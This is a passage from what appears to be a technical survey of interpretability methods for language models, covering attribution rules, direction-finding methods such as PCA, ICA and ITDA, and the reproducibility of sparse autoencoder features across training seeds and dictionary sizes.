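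The last of these, the half rule, halves the credit given to each input of a multiplication. If a gate multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6, the gradient with respect to each number is the other number, so value times gradient gives each input a credit of 6. The total is then 12, twice the output, and halving both credits brings it back to 6.

Freezing g(x) also helps where SiLU's slope is zero, which happens at its lowest point, near x = −1.28. An ordinary gradient there would assign no attribution to anything earlier, but the frozen coefficient is g(−1.28), or about 0.22. Because g(x) equals SiLU(x)/x, it is the average slope of SiLU between zero and x. For SiLU on its own, one backward pass therefore gives the same result as integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

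In tests on 100 prompt pairs where the model had to work out who receives an object, RelP improved on attribution patching most for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains for attention were smaller, possibly in part because RelP freezes attention weights and so gives no credit for changes in where a head attends. Arora and colleagues used RelP to find their circuit of about 200 neurons. This took one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients.

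Researchers choose RelP's rules, and the choice depends on the architecture. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) lists implementation invariance among the properties of integrated gradients, meaning that the scores depend only on the function a network computes, not on how it does so. RelP doesn't guarantee this because its rules apply to particular operations. That might be acceptable in interpretability, where researchers often want to know how the network computes something. But they then need a reason to prefer one set of rules, and agreement with exact patching is the most direct one available.

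### Differences of means and principal components

When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, they can look for its direction instead of tracing its effects. The difference of means, the unit vector u pointing from the average without the concept (m₋) to the average with it (m₊), serves both detection and steering. For detection, they compute u · x for a new activation x and compare it with a threshold, often the midpoint u · (m₊ + m₋)/2. For steering, they add the direction while the model runs:

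h′ = h + αu,

where α sets the strength. Setting α to ‖m₊ − m₋‖ moves the average activation without the concept exactly onto the average with it.

The method involves several choices, including the layer, the token positions to average over, and α, but the choice of texts matters most. If the examples of deception are all longer than the honest ones, u will partly represent length, and collecting more examples of the same sort won't fix this.

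The difference of means also does not account for how widely activations spread around each average. Suppose two groups differ by 2 on one coordinate, where the standard deviation is 10, and by 1 on another, where it is 0.1. Then u points mostly along the first coordinate, although the second separates the groups almost perfectly. Multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix C corrects for this. But C has about 295,000 distinct entries for the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 small, and estimating them well takes much more data than estimating two averages.

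PCA starts from the same matrix. With μ as the average activation, it computes

C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ

and returns the unit vector v that makes vᵀCv, the variance along v, as large as possible. The next component maximises the variance among directions at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example above, PCA would choose the noisy coordinate. High variance may reflect an important concept, but it may also come from a few tokens with very large activations. The analyst decides how many components to keep and whether to rescale the activations first.

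Subtracting the mean before PCA is usually harmless, but it is a problem when researchers run PCA on the differences between paired prompts, one with the concept and one without. The average difference is the shift they are looking for, so if they subtract it, PCA describes only how the pairs vary around that average.

### Independent component analysis

ICA selects directions by how far their values are from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), rather than by variance. Liu and Han reason that an interpretable direction is usually selective, meaning that it responds to some tokens and stays near zero on the rest, so its values form a tall spike at zero with a long tail. A random direction mixes many of these signals, and sums of many independent signals tend toward a Gaussian. Directions that look non-Gaussian are therefore good candidates for interpretable ones.

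Excess kurtosis measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is zero for a Gaussian and 95 for a direction that is 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all others. Liu and Han found that random directions in three language models scored near zero, SAE directions scored higher, and ICA directions scored highest. The SAE result is more informative than the ICA result because ICA selects for non-Gaussian directions, while nothing in SAE training rewards kurtosis.

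Their procedure, ICA Lens, works on one layer at a time:

1. Normalise: divide each activation by its length, so that a few very large ones don't dominate. This discards whatever information the length carried.
2. Centre: subtract the average activation μ.
3. Whiten: multiply by a matrix K that removes correlations and gives every direction a variance of one, so that z = K(x − μ).
4. Rotate: find the rotation W that makes the coordinates of s = Wz as non-Gaussian as possible.
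5. Check convergence: measure how much each direction was still moving at the last iteration, and accept the fit if all the movements are below a threshold.

After whitening, all directions have the same variance, so only the shapes of their distributions distinguish them. Liu and Han measure shape with the log-cosh contrast. For a direction w, the average of log cosh(w · z) is about 0.375 if the values are Gaussian, and FastICA searches for directions where the average is as far from 0.375 as possible. The one-in-a-hundred direction, scaled to a variance of one, gives about 0.10. Extreme tokens influence the fit less than they would with kurtosis, because log cosh grows roughly in proportion to large values, while kurtosis depends on their fourth power.

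The criterion misses some directions. A direction that is on for 21% of tokens and off for the rest might represent a clear concept, but its excess kurtosis of about zero and average log cosh of 0.37 are nearly the same as a bell curve's. The criterion is also biased toward narrow concepts. Liu and Han found that directions with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Such directions often respond to particular words or short phrases, which also makes them easy to label. Annotators gave high-confidence labels to 127 of 150 randomly sampled components.

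When the iterations run out, ICA Lens accepts the fit if at least 95% of the directions have converged, and flags the rest as unstable. Otherwise, it halves the number of directions and tries again, down to a minimum of 16. The number of directions at a layer can therefore depend on how hard the fit was as well as on what the layer contains.

Each component has two vectors. A row of R = WK measures how active the component is, and the matching column of the pseudoinverse of R is the direction to add when steering. The two vectors generally differ because whitening stretches some directions more than others. Scores can be negative, so the positive and negative ends of a component may need separate labels.

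### A dictionary without gradient training

*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) goes through a set of activations and approximates each one using the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold τ, it scales the activation to length one and adds it to the dictionary. Because ITDA builds its dictionary from stored activations, it can return more directions than the activation has dimensions, unlike PCA and ICA.

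ITDA rebuilds an activation using matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder for a fixed number of steps. In the earlier SAE example, the activation (3, 0) has matches of 3, 0 and 1.8 with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Matching pursuit picks the first direction, and subtracting its contribution leaves zero, so the result doesn't include the false 1.8 that ReLU let through.

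ITDA doesn't use gradient descent, but its dictionary can depend on the order of the data. For example, suppose three activations of length one lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 37° and 74°, the error threshold τ is 0.5, and each reconstruction can use only one entry. If ITDA starts with an empty dictionary and processes the activations in order of angle, it stores the first, reconstructs the second with an error of 0.36, and stores the third because its error is 0.92. If the 37° activation comes first, ITDA reconstructs both of the others with an error of 0.36, so the dictionary has one entry instead of two. Leask and colleagues think that data order could be very important for language models.

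Each entry comes with the prompt and token that produced it, which are a useful but not always reliable starting point for interpretation. One entry for Llama 3.1 70B came from the word "a" but responded most strongly to text about helping students with homework. ITDA used about 1.2 million tokens, while the SAEs it was compared with used hundreds of millions. On the small Pythia models, its reconstructions were generally better than those of ReLU SAEs but worse than those of TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, they were much worse than those of SAEs.

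### Randomness, choices and data

A method with no random step can still give different answers on different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the patching score of a component e as S(e, x, x_corr), which depends on both the clean prompt x and the corrupted prompt x_corr. An average over 100 pairs therefore estimates the average over all the pairs a researcher might have used. Researchers get the circuit by applying a cut-off to many such estimates, so small changes in the scores can move components across the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues found that the resulting circuits were often unstable.

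| Method | What is random | What the analyst chooses | What depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Nothing with replacement prompts; the noise, if the analyst corrupts prompts that way | Corrupted prompt, direction of the swap, components, output measure | The effect of each component |
| Attribution patching and EAP | Nothing | As above, plus the number of connections to keep | The gradients and the activation differences |
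| EAP-IG | Nothing | As for EAP, plus the number of steps and whether to blend inputs or activations | The gradients along the path between the prompts |
| RelP | Nothing | Propagation rules, baseline, output measure, cut-off | The frozen values and the activation differences |
| Difference of means | Nothing | Labels, layer, token positions, detection threshold, steering strength | Both averages, including any accidental difference between the groups |
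| PCA | Nothing in an exact calculation, though the signs are arbitrary | Centring, scaling, number of components | The mean and the covariance matrix |
| ICA | The starting rotation | Normalisation, contrast function, convergence threshold, initial number of components | The whitening matrix, the directions and whether the fit converges |
| ITDA | The initial dictionary or the data order, if the analyst randomises them | Error threshold, entries per reconstruction, data order | Every entry and the size of the dictionary |

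## Training the same autoencoder again with a different seed

Every SAE starts from random weights, so researchers test its seed sensitivity by training it again with a different seed and looking for the old features in the new dictionary. They can't match features by their position in the dictionary, because the order is arbitrary. If we shuffle an SAE's features but keep each encoder vector with its decoder direction, the SAE still computes the same thing.

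### Matching features across runs

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature in one dictionary with the most similar feature in the other, so several features can share a partner. One-to-one matching uses each feature at most once, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

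Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the other has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both features of the first dictionary with (1, 0), at cosines of 1 and 0.8, for an average of 0.9. One-to-one matching can use each direction only once, so it pairs (1, 0) with (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) with (0, 1), at cosines of 1 and 0.6, for an average of 0.8. If a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7, both features reappear under nearest-neighbour matching but only one does under one-to-one matching.

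Most studies set the cosine threshold for a match at 0.7. Two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be an accident. But two directions with a cosine of 0.7 still differ substantially, since even the best scaling of one leaves 1 − 0.7² = 51% of the other's squared length unexplained. Some researchers therefore report several measures. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) gives the average highest cosine, the share of features above 0.7, and the share that also pass a stricter test involving the encoder.

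### How many features two runs share

In early work, Braun and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs end to end, meaning that they trained them to preserve the language model's output, and found that different seeds gave similar dictionaries. They measured similarity by taking each feature's highest cosine similarity to any feature in the other dictionary, then averaging these values. But an average of 0.8 could mean either that every feature has a fairly close match or that 80% match perfectly and 20% have no counterpart.

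In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared individual features across seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Each SAE saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair features between SAEs, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

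Two SAEs that differed only in their random seed shared 42% of their features. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on an MLP in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, shared 30%. The matched pairs of features formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common.

The share of an SAE's features with no counterpart in any of the others fell slowly as more seeds were added. With nine SAEs, it was still about 35%. A curve that levels off above zero fit the results for two to nine seeds better than one that falls to zero, although nine is a small number of seeds to extrapolate from.

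Many of the unmatched features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to guess which texts activate it. Random guessing would score 0.5. In an example they picked for its contrast, one feature seemed to respond to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. Features that appeared in more SAEs had better descriptions on average, but some interpretable features evidently appear in one run and not in another.

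On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose suggest that the loss of any SAE has many local minima, that the seed affects which one training reaches, and that TopK may increase the effect of the seed because it is discontinuous. When two features are almost tied for the last of the k places, a tiny change in their scores switches one off and the other on, whereas ReLU features turn on and off gradually.

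### Reappearance probability

One rerun can show only that a feature did or did not come back. To estimate how often it does, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, all on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, with 16,384 features each and 64 active per token. They took one SAE as the anchor and gave each of its features the score

p̂ = (number of other SAEs containing a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7) / 95.

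The number of matches divided by 95, p̂, estimates the probability that the feature reappears. A feature is stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A stable feature therefore needs at least 91 matches (0.95 × 95 = 90.25), and an unstable one has at most 4 (0.05 × 95 = 4.75). For a feature with a true probability of 0.75, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 95), or about 0.04. The cut-offs are less sharp than they look, because a feature whose true probability is exactly 0.95 would get 91 or more matches only about half the time.

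The mean score was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues report 52% stable and 10% unstable features in one comparison, and 45% and 8% in another that appears to use the same settings. The remaining 38% and 47% fall between the cut-offs, so the division into stable and unstable features is useful but incomplete.

To find out how much the unstable features matter, they removed some of them from the SAE's reconstructions. Unstable features were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they removed four unstable features for every stable one. By those averages, this removes about 1.6 times as many unstable activations as stable ones. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, and GPT-2's predictions got only modestly worse when it ran on the altered reconstruction. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. Part of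 the difference may be because very strong activations are more common among stable features.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different kinds of text. One unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and one stable feature responded to "no longer" and similar phrases. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. GPT-5 could tell from the descriptions alone whether a feature was stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

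A feature can also fail to reappear because the new dictionary covers the same region with different directions. For example, one run might place three features in a plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, while another places them at 60°, 180° and 300°. No cosine between the two sets is above 0.5, so no features match, although both sets span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other SAEs well.

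However, this region is fairly large. By their measure of effective dimension, the unstable features occupy 59 to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable features. A random subspace of that size would capture around 60% of any set of directions, so the better evidence is that the approximation across seeds closely follows the one within a seed at every size they tried. They produced the same effect in synthetic data but don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

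### Why 75% and 30% are not directly comparable

Averaging the reappearance probabilities gives the share of features that a typical rerun would match. The 0.75 for GPT-2 is therefore the same type of quantity as the 30% for Llama, but the studies differ too much to conclude that the GPT-2 SAEs are two and a half times as reproducible. The Llama dictionary is eight times as large and describes an MLP's output in a much bigger model, while the GPT-2 dictionary describes the residual stream. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to agree, which can only lower the share. The choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching probably matters little, because both teams tried both methods and each got almost the same result with either.

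Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less across seeds, but Gerasimov and colleagues found mixed effects. When they enlarged their dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but rose from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia 160M. Longer training reduced the share in the main GPT-2 setting, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

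### Consistency as a standard measure

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between seeds, alongside reconstruction error and sparsity. A low reconstruction error does not show that seeds agree. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction can seem to have converged in short training runs while similarity between seeds is still within 1.5% of the level for random dictionaries.

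The measure that Song and colleagues propose is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For dictionaries A and B with n features each, it is

PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/n) max Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|,

where the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. In the earlier two-feature example, it is 0.8. They consider two or three runs enough for a stable estimate, though matching 65,536 features took them a few hours.

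The paper compared seven types of SAE, and TopK scored highest, with 0.82 on Pythia 160M and 0.79 on Gemma 2 2B. On Pythia, TopK features that were active more often matched their partners more closely. The average cosine was 0.51 for features active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. The score also depended on how many features were active at once, and the best setting for TopK was 20 on Pythia, the lowest value tried, and 80 on Gemma. The paper also proves that TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary under ideal conditions, which include near-perfect reconstruction and sufficiently varied data, but nobody can fully verify these conditions for a real language model.

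Matched features with higher cosines tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, and pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

ReLU SAEs with the L1 penalty scored only 0.47 on Pythia and 0.57 on Gemma, which contradicts both earlier studies. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2, 0.3% of the features in a ReLU SAE were unstable, compared with 10% in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active features. But the ReLU SAE explained less of the variance in the activations, 83% compared with 89% for the TopK SAE.

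The disagreement has several possible causes. PW-MCC averages over every feature, including those that rarely or never activate, and Song and colleagues found more of these in their ReLU SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term against dead features. Song and colleagues also compared each type of SAE at its most consistent setting, not at equal sparsity. For ReLU on Pythia, that setting was the highest penalty they tried, so a higher one might have been more consistent. Both studies that favoured ReLU made the comparison on GPT-2. Neither type is clearly more reproducible in general.

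### Making dictionaries more reproducible

If each run misses features that others find, one remedy is to combine runs. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) join independently trained SAEs into an ensemble. Gerasimov and colleagues select from the runs instead:

1. Pool the features of several SAEs, leaving out any that has a cosine of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool.
2. Estimate each feature's reappearance probability among the source SAEs.
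3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most probable features and train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. On a standard benchmark, it did slightly better at detecting concepts with a single feature and slightly worse on two tests of how cleanly features separate concepts. The brief training undid some of the gain in stability because some features moved toward directions that reappear less often. The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to get one.

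Other methods change how a single SAE works. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, noticed that the inner product of a feature's encoder vector e and decoder direction d tends to be near either 1 or 0, and that features near 1 are more likely to turn up in another SAE. They therefore fix it at 1 by computing e from a freely trained vector a:

e = a + d(1 − a · d)/‖d‖².

If a = (1, 0) and d = (0.6, 0.8), the correction is 0.4d, which gives e = (1.24, 0.32) and e · d = 1, as required. On Gemma 2 2B, the constraint made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training and almost eliminated dead features.

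In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder by solving for the feature strengths separately for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, the consistency of their dictionaries was 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE. Because the comparison is with an average, the advantage over a well-chosen SAE may be smaller.

Archetypal SAEs, from Fel and colleagues (2025), build each dictionary direction from fixed reference points, which a clustering algorithm derives from the activations. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung argue that the method's reported stability comes from how Fel and colleagues measured it. The clustering always gave the same points, so every run began with the same dictionary and only the order of the data changed. Studies of ordinary SAEs usually change the starting weights and keep the data order fixed.

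Brzozowski and Chung also object that cosines can exaggerate agreement when all activations share a large offset. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once we subtract the shared (10, 0).

A shared starting point can also affect comparisons between ordinary SAEs. Google used the same seed for every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection. Another team used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think the success of that matching probably depended on the shared seed.

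### Does a feature have to reappear to be real?

Reproducibility would be more useful if it showed which features correspond to something real. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) could test this in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* because they studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Biologists have annotated many positions in these sequences, so there are known facts to check the features against.

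For each annotated concept in each of 21 layers, Jedryszek and Crook selected the feature that detected it best. They measured that feature's stability as its average cosine similarity with its matches in SAEs trained with two other seeds. Features that detected their concept more accurately tended to be more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.51. But most of this correlation came from differences between types of concept. Features for particular amino acids were accurate and often reappeared across seeds, while features for biological functions were much less accurate and seldom reappeared. Within a single type, the correlation was only 0.09 to 0.19.

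Stability was useful for deciding which features to examine first. The researchers gave a language model examples that activated a feature, plus one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. They tested 141 rarely active features this way. Of the 17 with a stability of at least 0.5, 9 passed, compared with 8 of the other 124.

Jedryszek and Crook got better results from a simpler signal, the share of a feature's activity that fell on its most common amino acid, which can be calculated with only one SAE. Of the 17 features with the highest shares, 12 passed. The comparison is tentative because they thought of the signal after looking at the same features and because the language model itself relied heavily on amino acid identity.

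Discarding every feature below the 0.5 stability threshold would also have removed some of the most specific ones. One responded to the amino acid histidine in a short sequence called the HRD motif, and it picked out 9 of the 23 motifs in the data. Four others responded to sites where proteins bind zinc. All five had a stability between 0.21 and 0.41. Many unstable features in GPT-2 may be different directions within a shared subspace. These five did not seem to be, although five features are too few to settle this. The annotations show that the features track known biology, but they don't show that Boltz-1 uses these features.

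A feature can be meaningful even if it doesn't reappear. A dictionary that is too small for every pattern has to leave some out, and different runs may leave out different ones. Feature splitting may also differ from run to run. With few reruns, a feature can also be missed by chance. If it has a 0.3 probability of reappearing in each new SAE, it has a 0.7⁴ = 24% chance of being absent from all of four new SAEs.

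A feature that recurs across seeds can still be flawed, because a flaw that comes from the training objective, such as absorption, can recur with every seed. Two features can also point in the same direction but affect the model differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from an image model, separately removed the matching feature found by another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

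Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None did when Li shuffled the partners. At the layer where the removal takes place, the corresponding error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine of the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the two features' strengths agree across the parts of the images, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose the directions are identical and the overall strengths are equal, so c and r are both 1. If ρ is 0.8, the error is 0.4, and the pair fails at this layer. Li found that this calculation predicted the result of the full test for nearly all pairs.

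Because there is no unique dictionary, Paulo and Belrose treat an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations, not as a complete list of the features a model uses. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are valuable for exploration, but want evidence that the features are stable before anyone uses them to support claims about causes or safety.

Some claims depend more than others on features being stable across seeds. If someone removes a feature and the model's output changes as predicted, that is evidence about the direction they removed, whether or not training with another seed produces the same feature. But if someone searches a dictionary for a concept and finds no feature for it, as in the earlier Golden Gate Bridge example, training with another seed might still produce one.

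## Why several dictionaries can fit the same activations: theory and synthetic data

Several dictionaries may fit the same activations, so training an SAE again can turn up a feature that the first run missed. A dictionary is identifiable if it is the only one that can fit the activations, apart from harmless differences such as the order of its features. Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so researchers study identifiability with mathematics and with synthetic data, where they choose the features and can check whether an SAE finds them.

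### One minimum or many

Training itself may look like the cause of seed dependence. But researchers also train linear probes by gradient descent, and there the seed hardly matters. With labels y of 1 and −1, they fit the probe by minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(−y(w · x + b))) + λ‖w‖².

This loss is convex, so its value halfway between any two settings of w and b is never higher than the average of its values at those settings. When λ is above zero, it is strictly lower than that average, so two different probes can't both be best, because the probe halfway between them would have a lower loss. Convexity also means that training can't get stuck in a local minimum with a higher loss than the best probe's.

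An SAE's loss is not convex. For example, a dictionary with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0, 1) can rebuild any activation with two positive coordinates, and so can a copy with the two directions swapped. Averaging the two dictionaries makes both directions (0.5, 0.5), which can only rebuild activations whose coordinates are equal, so the loss is higher at the average than at either dictionary. The swap doesn't affect comparisons that match up the directions first, but a non-convex loss can also have minima whose directions really differ.

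Making the dictionary bigger would help only at an impractical size. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that an idealised version of the problem can be rewritten as a convex one if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 features for N activations. For a billion activations, that is 5 × 10¹⁷ features, about 30 billion times as many as in Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4.

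### Directions on a circle

Even a perfect optimiser could not remove the ambiguity if the data have no preferred directions. Suppose a model represents a concept as points spread evenly round a circle of radius 1. A dictionary with directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild every point exactly from the two nearest directions. A point at 0° needs a total strength of 1, a point at 60° needs 2, and the average round the circle is 1.65. If we turn all three directions by the same angle, some points need more strength and others less, but the average is still 1.65 and the error is still zero, so the loss does not change. The SAE can recover the plane, but the individual directions depend on where training started.

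A cosine threshold can make arbitrary directions look reproducible across runs. If two runs settle at random angles, their nearest directions are at most 60° apart, and a threshold of 0.7 counts them as a match whenever they are less than 45.6° apart. These features would therefore have a reappearance probability of 0.76. Chance matches are much rarer in regions with more dimensions.

Adding more directions keeps lowering the sparsity penalty. The average strength falls to 1.10 with six evenly spaced directions and to 1.02 with twelve. Dorrell shows that this continues until every ray of data leading out from the SAE's bias has its own direction, which on the circle means one feature per data point.

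PCA and ICA can't distinguish between the directions in this plane, because every direction has the same variance and distribution of values. This ambiguity comes from the data, so it exists whether or not anyone trains a second model.

Real models seem to use circles and other curved shapes, which researchers often call manifolds. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a cycle in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly. They argue that several sets of directions can describe the same manifold equally well, so we should expect different seeds to produce different features.

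Bhalla and colleagues tested how SAEs divide up such shapes. A small group of features can span the whole shape and work together everywhere on it, or each feature can cover its own part. The researchers built synthetic activations by adding points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. TopK SAEs came closest to using one small group per shape when about four features were active, and did worse with fewer or more. On Llama, five types of SAE needed more features than a shape had dimensions, and these features partly overlapped.

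This makes the geometric explanation of seed dependence plausible, but it is still inferred from how the features are arranged. It also applies better to concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature or colour, because they leave more freedom in which directions a dictionary learns. The days of the week form seven clusters, so a large enough dictionary can give each day its own direction, and rotating those directions would then raise the loss. The Llama SAEs did have features that favoured particular days.

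### When the true directions are known

Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related explanation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, using synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared across seeds with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspace those features spanned was still more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

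Unlike the even circle, these data have true directions, and the activations contain more information about them than the SAE extracts. Suppose an activation is the sum of some generic features and one feature g from the plane, and the SAE reconstructs the generic ones correctly but uses ĝ in place of g. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation and adding ĝ back leaves g. Gerasimov and colleagues did this for many activations, clustered the results, and used the cluster centres as new directions, which were noticeably closer to the true ones. However, they had to know how many features lay in the plane. When they fixed the new directions and retrained the encoder, reconstruction didn't improve.

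In real models, squared error may only weakly constrain an SAE in directions where activations vary little. When Gerasimov and colleagues changed the loss on GPT-2 to give these directions more weight, fewer features were unstable, but reconstruction became much worse.

Mathematics gives one guarantee of uniqueness, but SAEs generally fall outside it. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in a dictionary. A theorem by Donoho and Elad (2003) guarantees that an activation has only one sparse code in that dictionary if the number of active features is below

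(1 + 1/μ) / 2.

A large dictionary in a small space can't keep μ very low. A bound used in *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) implies that any 16,384 directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.035. The guarantee then covers at most 14 active features, but the main SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' study used 64. It also concerns only the strengths for a given dictionary, and finding the dictionary is harder.

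The guarantee is for the worst case, so recovery can still succeed beyond it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random true features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. By the same calculation, the guarantee ends at five. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and a target L0 of 20, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the true features while explaining 67 to 73% of the variance. TopK SAEs recovered nearly all the true features in one of the two versions of the data.

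Random, unrelated features only crudely approximate those in a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) therefore uses a much larger set of synthetic features that overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. Here too, SAEs could improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. Those with a matching pursuit encoder did so by exploiting the interference between overlapping directions. A more capable encoder can therefore make reconstruction error a less reliable measure of the dictionary's quality.

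*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to examine common tests of SAEs. Because the true directions and strengths are known, it can compare deliberately damaged SAEs with a perfect one that matches them exactly, a reference that researchers don't have for a language model.

### Flaws that the loss itself favours

Dorrell's theory helps to explain why flaws such as absorption can recur with every seed. It gives conditions that an ideal dictionary must meet at a minimum of the usual loss with an L1 penalty. For two features with strengths f₁ and f₂ and an angle θ between their directions, one condition is that

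−cos θ must lie within the range of f₂/mean(f₂) − 1, over all activations where f₁ = 0.

Let f₁ be a feature for dogs and f₂ a feature for labradors. Whenever the dog feature is off, the labrador feature is off too, so the range is the single value −1. The condition then requires cos θ = 1, so the two features must have the same direction. A dictionary that contains both as separate features is not at a minimum.

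Splitting avoids this by giving each breed its own feature. Absorption in effect narrows the dog feature to "a dog of some other breed". Both make the features mutually exclusive, which the condition allows. So the splitting and absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in real SAEs don't show that the language model lacks the general concept.

Minimizing the loss can also split a single quantity into two features. Suppose activations vary along one line and take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. With the bias at 1, one feature can represent them with strengths of 0 to 4, which average 2. With the bias at 3, two features pointing in opposite directions need strengths of 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which average 1.2. If 60% of the values are 1 and the rest are 5, the single feature has the lower average, 1.6 instead of 2. Dorrell shows that when the penalty is small, the best bias is the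 median, so a quantity that is at its lowest value less than half the time is represented by an opposite pair. Sun and colleagues (2025) had found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, among features active on 10 to 50% of tokens.

These results do not account for the limits that a real encoder adds. The conditions are also necessary but not sufficient, so they rule out some dictionaries but do not determine which of the remaining ones training will reach.

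### No dictionary size gives a final list

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain the true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), using SAEs of eight sizes on GPT-2, from 768 to 98,304 features. When they added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one, reconstruction usually improved if the feature's cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, so the smaller SAE had been missing information that the added feature captured.

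Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to "make sure". On text where it was active, error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the smallest SAE and 0.29 higher for the second-smallest.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite problem, because their features can often be broken down further. For example, a model might represent three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, but the sparsity penalty favours nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", because only one needs to be active at a time.

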